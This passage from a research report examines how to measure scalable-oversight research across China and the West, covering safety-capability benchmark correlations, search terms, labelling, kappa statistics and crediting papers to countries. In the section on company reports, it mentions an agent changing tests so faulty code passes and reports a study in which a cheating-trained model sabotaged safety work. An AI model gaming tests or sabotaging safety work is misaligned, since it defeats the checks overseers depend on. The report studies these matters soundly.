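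*Safetywashing* is the best-known attempt to measure how safety and capability are related rather than argue about it. Its figures describe the systems of 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now old.

The researchers, led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, began with scores on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and the researchers used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

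They then ranked the same models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. For n models without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

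The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren, Basart and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
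| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. Some correlations were negative, meaning that more capable models did worse on sycophancy and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

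#### Whether it tested oversight

The study uses GPQA and QuALITY to represent scalable oversight. Ren and his co-authors conclude from the high correlations that both are really capability benchmarks, and that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving performance.

The first conclusion is well supported for the models tested, but the second doesn't follow from the correlations. The models answered the questions themselves, and the study did not test whether a weak judge becomes more accurate after a debate or whether a person catches more errors with a critic's help.

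An oversight experiment *should* use a dataset on which stronger models do better, because if ability made no difference to the scores, there would be no gap between the overseer and the system. Bowman and colleagues used questions about long stories because a model could read the whole story and their participants could not.

Suppose a judge answers 60% of the questions correctly alone and 70% after a debate between the same two models. The ten-point rise measures the effect of debate, which could be large or small however strongly scores on the dataset correlate with capabilities. This comparison works because the researchers keep the models fixed.

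*Safetywashing* anticipates this reply and argues that such norms are weak. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers face pressure to raise the score by any means, including using a more capable model. The paper cites earlier work on image corruption, where researchers gradually moved away from measures that controlled for capability. It also notes that people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for feedback on reasoning steps and for better mathematics scores. This is a good reason to check each paper for a capability control, but not to dismiss papers that have one.

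#### Replies since 2024

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. The commenter shash42 objected that the correlations describe the history of AI models more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. Someone could therefore get a lower correlation by choosing a different set of models.

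In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, co-author adamk largely accepted this. He agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but he defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a later example of that dependence. It examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and identify the unsafe ones, a task closer to oversight than answering science questions. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly passes, was only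 0.16, though it had been 0.85 across the first nine models.

R-Judge has a different problem, which is that a new judge could score higher by raising more false alarms. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are right, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

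Safety also has no single measure to compare with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, but benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often ranked them differently from others with the same label. The study does not treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions. But two people could reach opposite conclusions about a method's effect on safety by choosing different benchmarks.

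Relative effect is therefore impractical as the main basis for classifying papers in a count by country. Content is a better basis for measuring evidence, provided that the readers also record each paper's stated aim so that framing can be compared between countries.

### Incentives to use either frame

Framing could differ without anyone trying to mislead. An author writing for a machine-learning conference has reason to open with a result that reviewers will recognise as important, and the same author may open with risk when writing for safety researchers. The two abstracts of *Safetywashing* fit this pattern, although they do not show why the opening changed.

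*Safetywashing* warns that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. This incentive is probably weaker in China if, as ChinaTalk reports, independent safety organisations there have almost no money. A Western group and a Chinese group could then describe the same experiment differently because only the Western group had a safety funder to apply to.

Chinese institutions have other reasons to use safety language. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs include officials from a police research institute and the country's internet emergency centre. At the group's first meeting, he called on participants to anticipate frontier risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, named agent safety and safety guardrails among its priorities for 2026.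 These priorities could encourage researchers to frame their work as safety without using the term "scalable oversight". The change would then show up under the aim rule but not under the term rule.

Companies have incentives to frame research as either capability or safety work. Customers pay for performance, but a company under pressure from the public or regulators may want to appear responsible, and *Safetywashing* lists public relations as one source of misleading safety claims. Company structure can also blur the distinction. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the new department grew out of a data team, and its work includes generating synthetic data and evaluating data quality for ByteDance's models. A paper on model judges from such a department could be about safety, data quality or both.

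#### The 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen has also argued that safety and capability should advance together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Zhou co-wrote, presents this as a guiding principle for developing artificial general intelligence. On a graph of safety against capability, balanced progress would follow a 45-degree line. The paper allows some departure from this line. It also proposes red lines, which AI development must not cross, and yellow lines, which give earlier warning.

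The angle is a metaphor, since safety and capability have no common unit and rescaling either axis would change the slope. Even so, a method that improved safety and capability equally would suit a developer trying to stay on the line, whereas *Safetywashing* would not treat it as distinct safety progress. The principle and *Safetywashing* are compatible, because a developer could also keep the balance by running separate safety and capability projects.

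Yang, Lu and colleagues' classification of existing research shows how capability and safety framings can merge. They place scalable oversight in an "Intervenable" layer of trustworthy AI and class OpenAI's o1 as a basic example of the "Reflectable" layer above it. OpenAI promoted o1 as a model that reasons better, so the same advance can count as a step towards trustworthiness in one scheme and a gain in capability in another.

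An author who accepts the 45-degree principle has a sincere reason to report both benchmark gains and safety benefits in an abstract. ETO's rule might exclude the paper if the benchmark gains dominate. How often this happens is unknown. The principle is associated with a leading Chinese laboratory, but that is not evidence that most Chinese authors follow it.

### Oversight inside company reports

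Some relevant work never becomes a separate paper. A company may develop a judge or a defence against reward hacking while building a model, then describe it in a few pages of a long technical report. The title names the model, and the abstract usually focuses on the model's capabilities.

According to Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, DeepSeek used a generative reward model for V4 on tasks whose results are hard to verify, which reduced its need for human labels. This resembles scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, but a count limited to documents mainly about oversight would exclude the V4 report. Similarly, *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, a newsletter article, describes how Alibaba separated the agent's task, the software that lets it use tools, and the verifier that decides whether it succeeded. The article presents the verifier as part of a method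 for training a better agent.

Reward hacking by agents is harder to classify. An agent told to fix a program might instead change the tests so that the faulty program passes. A company has a commercial reason to prevent this, because its customers want working code, and a safety reason, because the agent is defeating the check that people rely on.

Concordia AI treated DeepSeek's efforts to mitigate this problem as safety news in its brief of 15 October 2026. A month earlier, DeepSeek's own announcement of its V4.1-Flash model had instead led with the words "smarter, faster, more efficient" and with benchmark results (DeepSeek, 2026). A product announcement is a poor guide to everything a company studies, but someone looking for safety research would have little reason to start there.

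Western developers often publish a major model with a system card, which reports safety tests as well as capabilities. A reward hacking result in a system card's safety section is easy to recognise as safety work, even if the company also fixed the problem to sell a better coding tool. The same result is easier to miss in the training section of a technical report. Counting system cards but not technical reports would therefore favour the country whose companies publish more system cards.

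A company can also turn the subject into a separate safety study. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety work and cooperate with hackers. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by roughly 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The intervention failed as a way to get working code, so it counts as progress only if the wider misbehaviour is measured. A study designed to improve coding scores would have had no reason to measure it.

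## Search terms, labelling and their errors

Scalable oversight results appear in safety papers, mathematics papers and company reports, so counting them requires choosing search terms. Any set of terms misses some relevant papers and returns some irrelevant ones. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, and precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. If either differs between Chinese and Western papers, the search itself changes the measured gap.

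### Narrow and broad queries

A narrow query searches for the field's own terms ("scalable oversight", "superalignment" and "weak-to-strong"), while a broad query searches for technique names ("reward model", "LLM-as-a-judge", "critique" and "verifier"). The queries resemble the term rule and the technique rule, but they only collect candidate papers. A team could run the broad query and then keep only the papers that pass the setting rule.

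The narrow query would find *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, which has one of the search terms in its title and opens with the difficulty of judging models that surpass human understanding. It would miss *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which is about how AI systems can keep improving once they are better than people. The researchers trained a reward model on easier mathematics problems and used it to score solutions to harder ones. This is close to an oversight experiment, but the paper's subtitle uses "scalable alignment" instead of the query's term, "scalable oversight".

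Some of the papers the narrow query finds are irrelevant. *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) is a general survey of alignment whose abstract mentions scalable oversight only as an open challenge. Other false hits come from different fields, such as image recognition, where "weak-to-strong consistency" means training a model to give the same answer for lightly and heavily distorted versions of a picture. No weaker model supervises a stronger one in this method. If Chinese groups write more of these image papers than Western groups do, the narrow query will overcount China.

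The narrow query also returns papers that are on the subject but contain no experiment. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) surveys superalignment research, and *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues for more of it. ETO's definition of AI safety research covers reviews but usually not research agendas, so it might include the survey and exclude the argument for more research. A team counting only experimental papers would exclude both.

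The broad query would find *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by matching "reward model". It would also return JudgeLM, J1 and a lot of ordinary product engineering, along with unrelated papers that use one of the same words. Cryptographers call the party who checks a proof a verifier, reliability engineers use Markov reward models, and "critique" appears in essays about the technology industry. Shortening "critique" to "critic" to catch more papers would also return work on actor–critic methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms.

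The broad query, despite its size, can miss papers that the narrow one finds. A paper on debate or on when a person should interrupt an agent, for example, might use none of the four technique names. It is therefore safer to run both queries, merge the results and remove duplicates before labelling.

Earlier counts mostly controlled one of the two errors, the inclusion of irrelevant papers. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers up to 2019. It adjusted each query in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then used the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. It did not report recall, but warned that its queries could lead to over- or underestimates.

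Tuning a query for precision alone tends to lower its recall. Juric and colleagues' query for value alignment also required the words "artificial" and "ethics", which would exclude a technical paper that never mentions ethics. They left out some topics, such as verifiability, because no query for them gave clean results. The same approach would favour weak-to-strong generalization over critique and reward modelling, because only the first has a distinctive name.

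### Searching in Chinese

Chinese authors express the same idea in several ways, so translating the English terms one by one isn't enough. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, shows academic usage for most of the terms.

| English term | Chinese form | Difficulty in searching |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 可扩展监督 | Also appears as 可扩展的人类监督, "scalable human oversight" |
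| Superalignment | 超级对齐, 超对齐 | Both forms are in use |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 弱到强泛化 | Less well attested than the others |
| Reward model | 奖励模型 | Reward modelling is 奖励建模 |
| Critique | 批评 | The everyday word for criticism |
| Judge | 裁判 | Also a sports referee, and part of the term for court judgments |
| Verifier | 验证器 | A literal translation, to be tested before use |

Ji and colleagues use both forms of "scalable oversight" and both forms of "superalignment" in one article. An exact search for 可扩展监督 would miss the longer form, which has extra characters in the middle. Searching for 监督 alone would be far too broad, because it also means "supervised" in terms such as 监督学习 (supervised learning) and 监督微调 (supervised fine-tuning).

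The evidence for 弱到强泛化 is weaker. It comes from the Chinese version of *Superalignment*, a glossary entry by the computer vision company Ultralytics. The entry refers to scalable oversight with 监管, which more often means regulation, so it is a less reliable guide than an academic survey.

Ji and colleagues call the human judge of a debate 裁判, but Chinese authors may not use that word for a language model that grades answers. A literal translation of "LLM-as-a-judge" would be 大语言模型作为评判者, though a team should check a few dozen Chinese abstracts before settling on any term. Searching Chinese databases for the English terms also helps, because Chinese authors often add them in brackets.

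The Chinese term for the wider field, 人工智能安全, covers AI security as well as AI safety, so Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* translates it as "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. A search for the term would mix papers on data protection with work such as Ji and colleagues' survey, which lists 人工智能安全 as a keyword and gives "AI Safety" as the English equivalent. Counting every result as safety research would inflate the Chinese total, so a reader has to judge from each paper's content which sense applies.

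#### Papers published only in Chinese

Omitting papers published only in Chinese, as ETO does, has the opposite effect. Suppose a search finds 80% of relevant papers in English, and a quarter of China's relevant papers are published only in Chinese. Its recall for China is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, even though it finds the same share of English papers from every country.

Nobody appears to have measured how much scalable oversight research exists only in Chinese. The Chinese experiments described so far all appeared in English, which suggests the share may be small. But this is weak evidence, because English-language searches and newsletters are the easiest way to find such papers.

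Language is also an unreliable filter. Ji and colleagues' survey is written in Chinese but has an English title and abstract, so a filter that checks only those could treat it as an English paper. It also refers readers to a longer English version, the survey *AI Alignment*. A team that adds a Chinese database such as CNKI to its search should match Chinese and English versions, or it will count some work twice.

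English-only rules are common even where they fit the subject badly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of safety research on languages with little training data, required papers to be published in English.

### How unequal errors create a gap

A short derivation gives the size of the bias. Let T be the true number of relevant papers from a country and F the number of papers that a search finds. The relevant papers among those found can be counted in two ways, as recall × T or as precision × F. Setting the two equal gives:

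papers found = true number × recall / precision

Dividing the Chinese figure by the Western one gives:

observed ratio = true ratio × (Chinese recall / Western recall) × (Western precision / Chinese precision)

The two precisions are in the reverse order because irrelevant papers add to a count, so a search with low precision for one country makes that country look more productive.

Suppose China and the West have each published 100 relevant papers. The table shows what two searches would find, with invented rates.

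| | Narrow, China | Narrow, West | Broad, China | Broad, West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Relevant papers found | 40 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All papers found | 50 | 100 | 900 | 600 |

The narrow search finds 50 Chinese papers and 100 Western ones, so China appears to produce half as much when there is no true gap. The difference comes entirely from the search's lower recall for Chinese papers. A narrow search would err in this direction if Chinese authors more often describe oversight methods as performance gains.

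With the broad search, China appears to be ahead by 50%, although there is again no true gap. Recall is now high and equal for both groups, but the search also finds 810 irrelevant Chinese papers and 510 irrelevant Western ones. This could happen if China published more ordinary engineering work on reward models and judges.

If a query misses the same share of Chinese and Western papers, the ratio between the two counts doesn't change. A query that finds more papers overall can therefore make the measured gap less accurate if it favours one group. For example, adding English synonyms that mostly Western authors use would raise overall recall but widen the difference in recall between Western and Chinese papers.

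### From search results to labels

#### ETO's classifier

ETO trained its classifier on the output of simple labelling functions, each with a precision of at least 74%. For example, a function might mark every article that mentions "adversarial examples" as safety research. ETO measured the functions' precision on one set of articles and tested the finished classifier on another.

The classifier's own precision could be higher than 74% if the errors of several functions partly cancel out, or lower if the functions share the same mistakes. ETO says that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

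ETO chose its labelling functions by precision, as Juric and colleagues chose their queries. A function that looks for "scalable oversight" would probably pass the precision test easily, but it would label few articles. A critic paper written in the language of code generation might match none of the functions, although the classifier could still accept it if it resembled other papers with a safety label.

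The functions could also treat countries differently without using any information about country. If a function based on publication year made recent articles more likely to count, it would favour the country whose output had grown faster, which is China in ETO's data. The year's effect on the final classifier is unknown.

#### Labelling by language models

A newer approach uses a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. The fullest example is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of how little researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each paper's main contribution was in safety or ethics,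 which left 6,442.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers, 75 known ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, but their false positive rate was 41%. The rate must be lower for ordinary papers at these conferences, since only about 13% of NeurIPS papers matched either list. The 41% may include ethics papers that matched safety keywords.

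The recall of 91% is probably too high because Roytburg and Miller drew the known safety papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. Papers in safety surveys are likely to use the surveys' vocabulary, and a DeepSeek paper on proof checking would be unlikely to appear in such a test. Testing a query for scalable oversight on a reading list compiled under that name would have the same flaw, and measured recall would be highest for the country whose researchers use the name most.

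Their published search terms include "scalable oversight", "process supervision" and "human feedback", but not "superalignment", "weak-to-strong" or "reward model". They also excluded preprints, partly to avoid counting a paper twice if it later appeared at a conference. For scalable oversight, this would remove technical reports that companies publish themselves.

The instructions given to the model matter as much as the keywords. Roytburg and Miller told it to judge a paper's core focus rather than rely on keywords. This works for counting research mainly about safety, but a model with such instructions would probably reject an oversight experiment presented as a way to improve mathematics. A team using the setting rule would have to ask the model about the overseer instead, and give it the methods section, since abstracts often omit how the overseer compares with the system it supervises.

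Different models can also give different answers to the same instructions. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five language models score the similarity of AI safety policy documents, and the choice of model substantially affected the results. Three human experts largely agreed on the two pairs of documents they assessed, but the models' scores differed from theirs. Comparing policy documents differs from classifying papers, but the study is a good reason to repeat a count with a second model.

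*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) gives a practical way to label papers with two models. Each labelled the same 488 papers by whether the research used commercial language models, open ones or both. A person read the 84 papers on which the two models disagreed or were both unsure. The researchers also checked 81 of the 404 papers on which the models agreed and corrected the three errors they found.

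Three of the 81 checked papers had wrong labels, a rate of 3.7%. If the same rate holds for the 323 unchecked papers, about 12 wrong labels remain. In all three errors, the models labelled a paper "commercial" or "open" when it used both. Systematic errors like these don't average out in a larger sample. If two models both missed safety aims stated late in a paper, for example, their labels would agree, but a count of oversight papers would still miss the same kind of work.

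### Agreement between readers

Human readers make mistakes too, and some cases have no obvious answer, such as DeepSeek-GRM's sentence about human oversight. The usual safeguard is double coding, in which two people label the same papers independently, then discuss their disagreements or bring in a third reader.

Plain agreement can give a flattering picture when relevant papers are rare. Suppose two readers each accept 10 papers out of 100, but only five of these are the same papers. They agree on those five and on the 85 papers that both reject, or 90% of the total, even though each rejects half of what the other accepts. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

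κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each accept 10% of papers at random would both accept 1% and both reject 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With an observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people who labelled 120 of the language model's filtering decisions. This figure appears to be plain agreement, because they also report that the two people agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions, which is exactly 0.925. If each person accepted about half of the papers, the true kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

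High agreement shows that readers apply a rule consistently, but they may be making the same mistake. Two readers who both treat any mention of superhuman AI as a safety aim will often agree, and will accept papers that the rule should exclude. Calculating kappa separately for each country also helps. If readers agree on Western papers but often disagree on Chinese ones, the rule may depend on writing habits that are more common in the West.

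### Correcting a count country by country

A hand-labelled sample can correct the count if it includes papers the classifier rejected. Reading only the accepted papers measures precision but not recall.

Suppose a team merges the results of its narrow and broad queries and gets 2,000 Chinese papers and 1,500 Western ones. A classifier marks some of them as oversight research. The team reads all the marked papers and a random sample of the rest.

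| | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the pool | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Marked by the classifier | 50 | 100 |
| Marked papers that are relevant | 40 | 80 |
| Unmarked papers | 1,950 | 1,400 |
| Unmarked papers read | 325 | 280 |
| Relevant papers in that sample | 10 | 4 |
| Estimated relevant papers among the unmarked | 60 | 20 |
| Corrected total | 100 | 100 |

In the sample of unmarked Chinese papers, 10 of 325 are relevant. Applying that share to all 1,950 unmarked papers suggests that about 60 relevant papers were missed. Adding the 40 correctly marked papers gives an estimated total of 100. The same steps also give 100 for the West, so the apparent gap between 50 Chinese papers and 100 Western ones disappears.

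The classifier misses 60% of the relevant Chinese papers but only 20% of the relevant Western ones. This difference barely shows in its accuracy, because most papers in the pool are irrelevant and easy to reject. It labels 96.5% of the Chinese papers correctly (about 70 errors) and 97.3% of the Western ones (about 40 errors), or 97% overall.

Correcting for pooled recall doesn't change the ratio between the two countries, because it multiplies both counts by the same number. The classifier finds 120 of the 200 relevant papers, a recall of 0.6. Using that figure for both countries would change the counts from 50 and 100 to about 67 and 133. The total of 200 would be right, but China would still appear to produce half as many papers.

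Even a classifier with the same error rates for China and the West can create a gap. Suppose it accepts 90% of relevant papers and 5% of irrelevant ones. If China has 100 relevant papers in a pool of 4,000, and the West has 100 in a pool of 2,000, the classifier accepts 285 Chinese papers and 185 Western ones, because the Chinese pool contains more irrelevant papers. Precision therefore has to be estimated separately for Chinese and Western papers.

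The main weakness of this correction is its uncertainty. The sample of 325 papers contained 10 relevant ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 109 for the number of missed Chinese papers. The corrected total could then be from 73 to 149 for Chinese papers and from 88 to 131 for Western ones. Because these ranges overlap, the team cannot say which side is ahead, even after reading more than 750 papers.

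The team could narrow these ranges by reading more of the unmarked papers that seem likely to be relevant, such as those whose abstracts mention human judgement, and fewer of the others. It would then need to weight each group by its real size. The correction covers only papers in the pool. To find those that neither query returned, the team could follow citations from known oversight papers, starting from equally thorough Chinese and Western lists so that the search doesn't favour one side.

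### A preregistered study of alignment papers

With so many possible queries, rules and corrections, a team could choose the combination that gives the result it expected. Preregistration reduces this risk because researchers publish their sampling and coding plan before they see the results.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a preregistered study of how alignment researchers report evidence. The study will randomly sample at least 30 papers, divided among four areas: reinforcement learning from human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness. Two people will code each paper for five yes-or-no features, such as whether it cites an independent check of its main claim. A written rule limits the evidence the coders may use.

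Several parts of this design would suit a count of oversight papers. Yes-or-no features are easier to code consistently than overall relevance, so a team could ask separately whether a paper uses the field's terms, states a safety aim and tests a weaker overseer. Each of the four counting rules would then have its own column. The design also divides its sample by area so that small areas aren't missed by chance. A count of oversight papers would divide its sample by country and technique.

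The full study is still in progress, and only its pilot has results. Navaie alone coded the pilot's 10 papers, so it doesn't measure agreement between readers. None of the 10 cited an independent check (95% confidence interval 0% to 27.8%), and four reported worst-case or adversarial results (16.8% to 68.7%). The paper presents these figures as indicative only.

The paper also reports a weighted kappa of 0.79, but this comes from a separate exercise in which Navaie scored eight well-known alignment papers against a set of proposed research standards. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 scores to compare. Weighted kappa treats small differences in score as less serious than large ones. The two scorers largely agreed on those three papers, but this is not evidence about the pilot's reliability.

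Thirty papers, 15 from China and 15 from the West, would be too few to compare the two. If five of the 15 papers from one group passed the setting rule, the estimate for that group would be 33%, with a confidence interval from about 15% to 58%. Only a very large difference between the groups would be detectable.

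## Assigning papers to countries, companies and universities

After listing the oversight papers, a team has to decide which countries and institutions to credit for each one. Many papers have authors in several countries, or at both a university and a company. The rule for dividing credit can shrink, widen or reverse a measured gap.

### Whole and fractional counting

ETO uses whole counting, which gives a country full credit for a paper if at least one author works there. The *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, where ETO publishes its country figures, gives the example of an article with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo. It counts as one article for the United States and one for Japan. Organisations receive credit in the same way.

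Because a paper can count more than once, the country totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting instead divides one credit per paper. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) divides it equally among authors, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France gives those countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. One can also divide the credit equally among organisations or countries.

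Suppose six people write a paper on how a weak judge can supervise a strong model. Three work at a Chinese university, one at a Chinese company and two at an American university. The table shows the credit each receives.

| Method | Chinese university | Chinese company | American university | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
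| Fractional, by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fractional, by country | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Whole counting gives China and the United States equal credit, although two thirds of the paper's authors work in China. Dividing credit by organisation gives the company twice as much as dividing it by author, because its one researcher then counts as much as the three at the Chinese university.

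*A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) treats whole counting as a measure of participation in research, and fractional counting as more convenient for evaluation because the shares add up to 100%. Participation matters in oversight research too, because a company whose researcher helps run one debate experiment learns how to run the next, even if she was one of six authors.

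#### What the choice does to China's figures

Across all the sciences, fractional counting lowers China's total but seems to improve its position. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), China's publication count falls by 12%, from 265,850 to 232,774. In *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020), China loses about 9% of its publications but rises from second in the world to first, so the previous leader must have lost more.

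These figures are old, and they compare single countries. In a comparison between China and the West as a whole, splitting credit for an American–British paper doesn't lower the Western total, because both shares stay in the West. Splitting credit affects this comparison only for papers with authors in both China and the West.

Suppose Western authors have contributed to 100 oversight papers and Chinese authors to 60, with 20 papers appearing in both totals. Under whole counting, the West leads by 1.67 to 1. Splitting each shared paper equally takes 10 from each total, leaving 90 and 50, and the lead grows to 1.8 to 1. If two thirds of the authors on the shared papers work in China, as in the six-author example, dividing by author gives about 87 and 53, and the lead shrinks slightly to 1.63 to 1. Fractional counting could therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on who writes the shared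 papers.

### Concordia's anchor authors

In machine learning, the authors listed last on a paper are usually the senior researchers who supervised it. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected the final two or three authors listed on each paper in its dataset and called them "anchor" authors. It applied its three-paper threshold for key research groups to these researchers.

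Concordia decided whether a paper was Chinese by testing for a substantial Chinese contribution, not by using anchor authors. The six-author paper would presumably pass that test.

The anchor rule would be a risky way to assign papers to countries. If the two Americans are listed last on the six-author paper, a team that checks the last two names will find no Chinese anchor author, while a team that checks the last three will find one. If the three people from the Chinese university are listed last, both teams will find only Chinese anchor authors.

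*Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) examines a similar method, which credits the whole paper to the country of the corresponding author (the one who answers questions about it). This avoids double counting but makes the result depend on one author. Either method is better for judging who leads oversight research than for measuring how much each country contributes.

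### Where an author belongs

All of these methods assume that each author has one country. For some of the people most relevant to this comparison, that isn't clear.

#### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft Research Asia is in China but belongs to an American company. Concordia's 2024 report lists it among the key Chinese groups, but classifying it by ownership would make it American. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) break down company research by the company's origin, which could also make the laboratory American.

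Microsoft Research Asia is large enough for its classification to matter. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) covers papers written jointly by companies and academic institutions at two major AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Microsoft Research Asia contributed to 612 of these papers, more than any other company or laboratory. Alibaba came second with 544, and the rest of Microsoft came third with 407.

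Adding up the ten companies and laboratories with the most joint papers gives two opposite results:

| | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia counted as Chinese | 1,522 | 583 |
| Microsoft Research Asia counted as American | 910 | 1,195 |

China leads by a factor of 2.6 in the first row, while the United States leads by 31% in the second. A few papers involve several companies and so count more than once in these sums, but that cannot explain a reversal of this size.

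Assigning papers by laboratory location is better for studying where research happens and for most questions about national policy, since a laboratory in China hires locally and works under Chinese law. Assigning them by laboratory ownership is better for studying which companies could use the results first.

#### ByteDance staff in the United States

ByteDance is the reverse case, a Chinese company whose relevant work was done by researchers in the United States. For that reason, Concordia included the company's Responsible AI team among its key Chinese groups in 2024 but left ByteDance off a chart of the groups' locations. That is defensible because the list and the chart serve different purposes. But a count by country needs a single rule, and these papers would be Chinese by ownership and American by location.

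Automated data may not distinguish a company's foreign lab from its parent. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of articles behind its figures, ETO assigns an organisation the country listed in its Research Organization Registry entry, if it has one. An author at ByteDance in California could then count as Chinese if ETO's software matched her to an entry for the parent company. The software would also have to distinguish Microsoft Research Asia from Microsoft.

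#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China, but data sources often treat it separately. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside China in its analysis of international collaboration. In ETO's corpus, special administrative regions such as Hong Kong "may or may not appear" separately. Concordia's 2024 report covers work led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong.

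If a team separates Hong Kong from China and does not count it as Western, the comparison leaves out Hong Kong's oversight papers. A paper with authors in Beijing and Hong Kong would also count as international, and dividing the credit by country would then give mainland China only half. Searching addresses for "Hong Kong" would also misclassify the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is on the mainland.

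Such mistakes are also easy to make by hand. Yamauchi and Katsurai describe nine of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers as Chinese, but one of the nine is Nanyang Technological University, which is in Singapore.

#### Chinese researchers abroad

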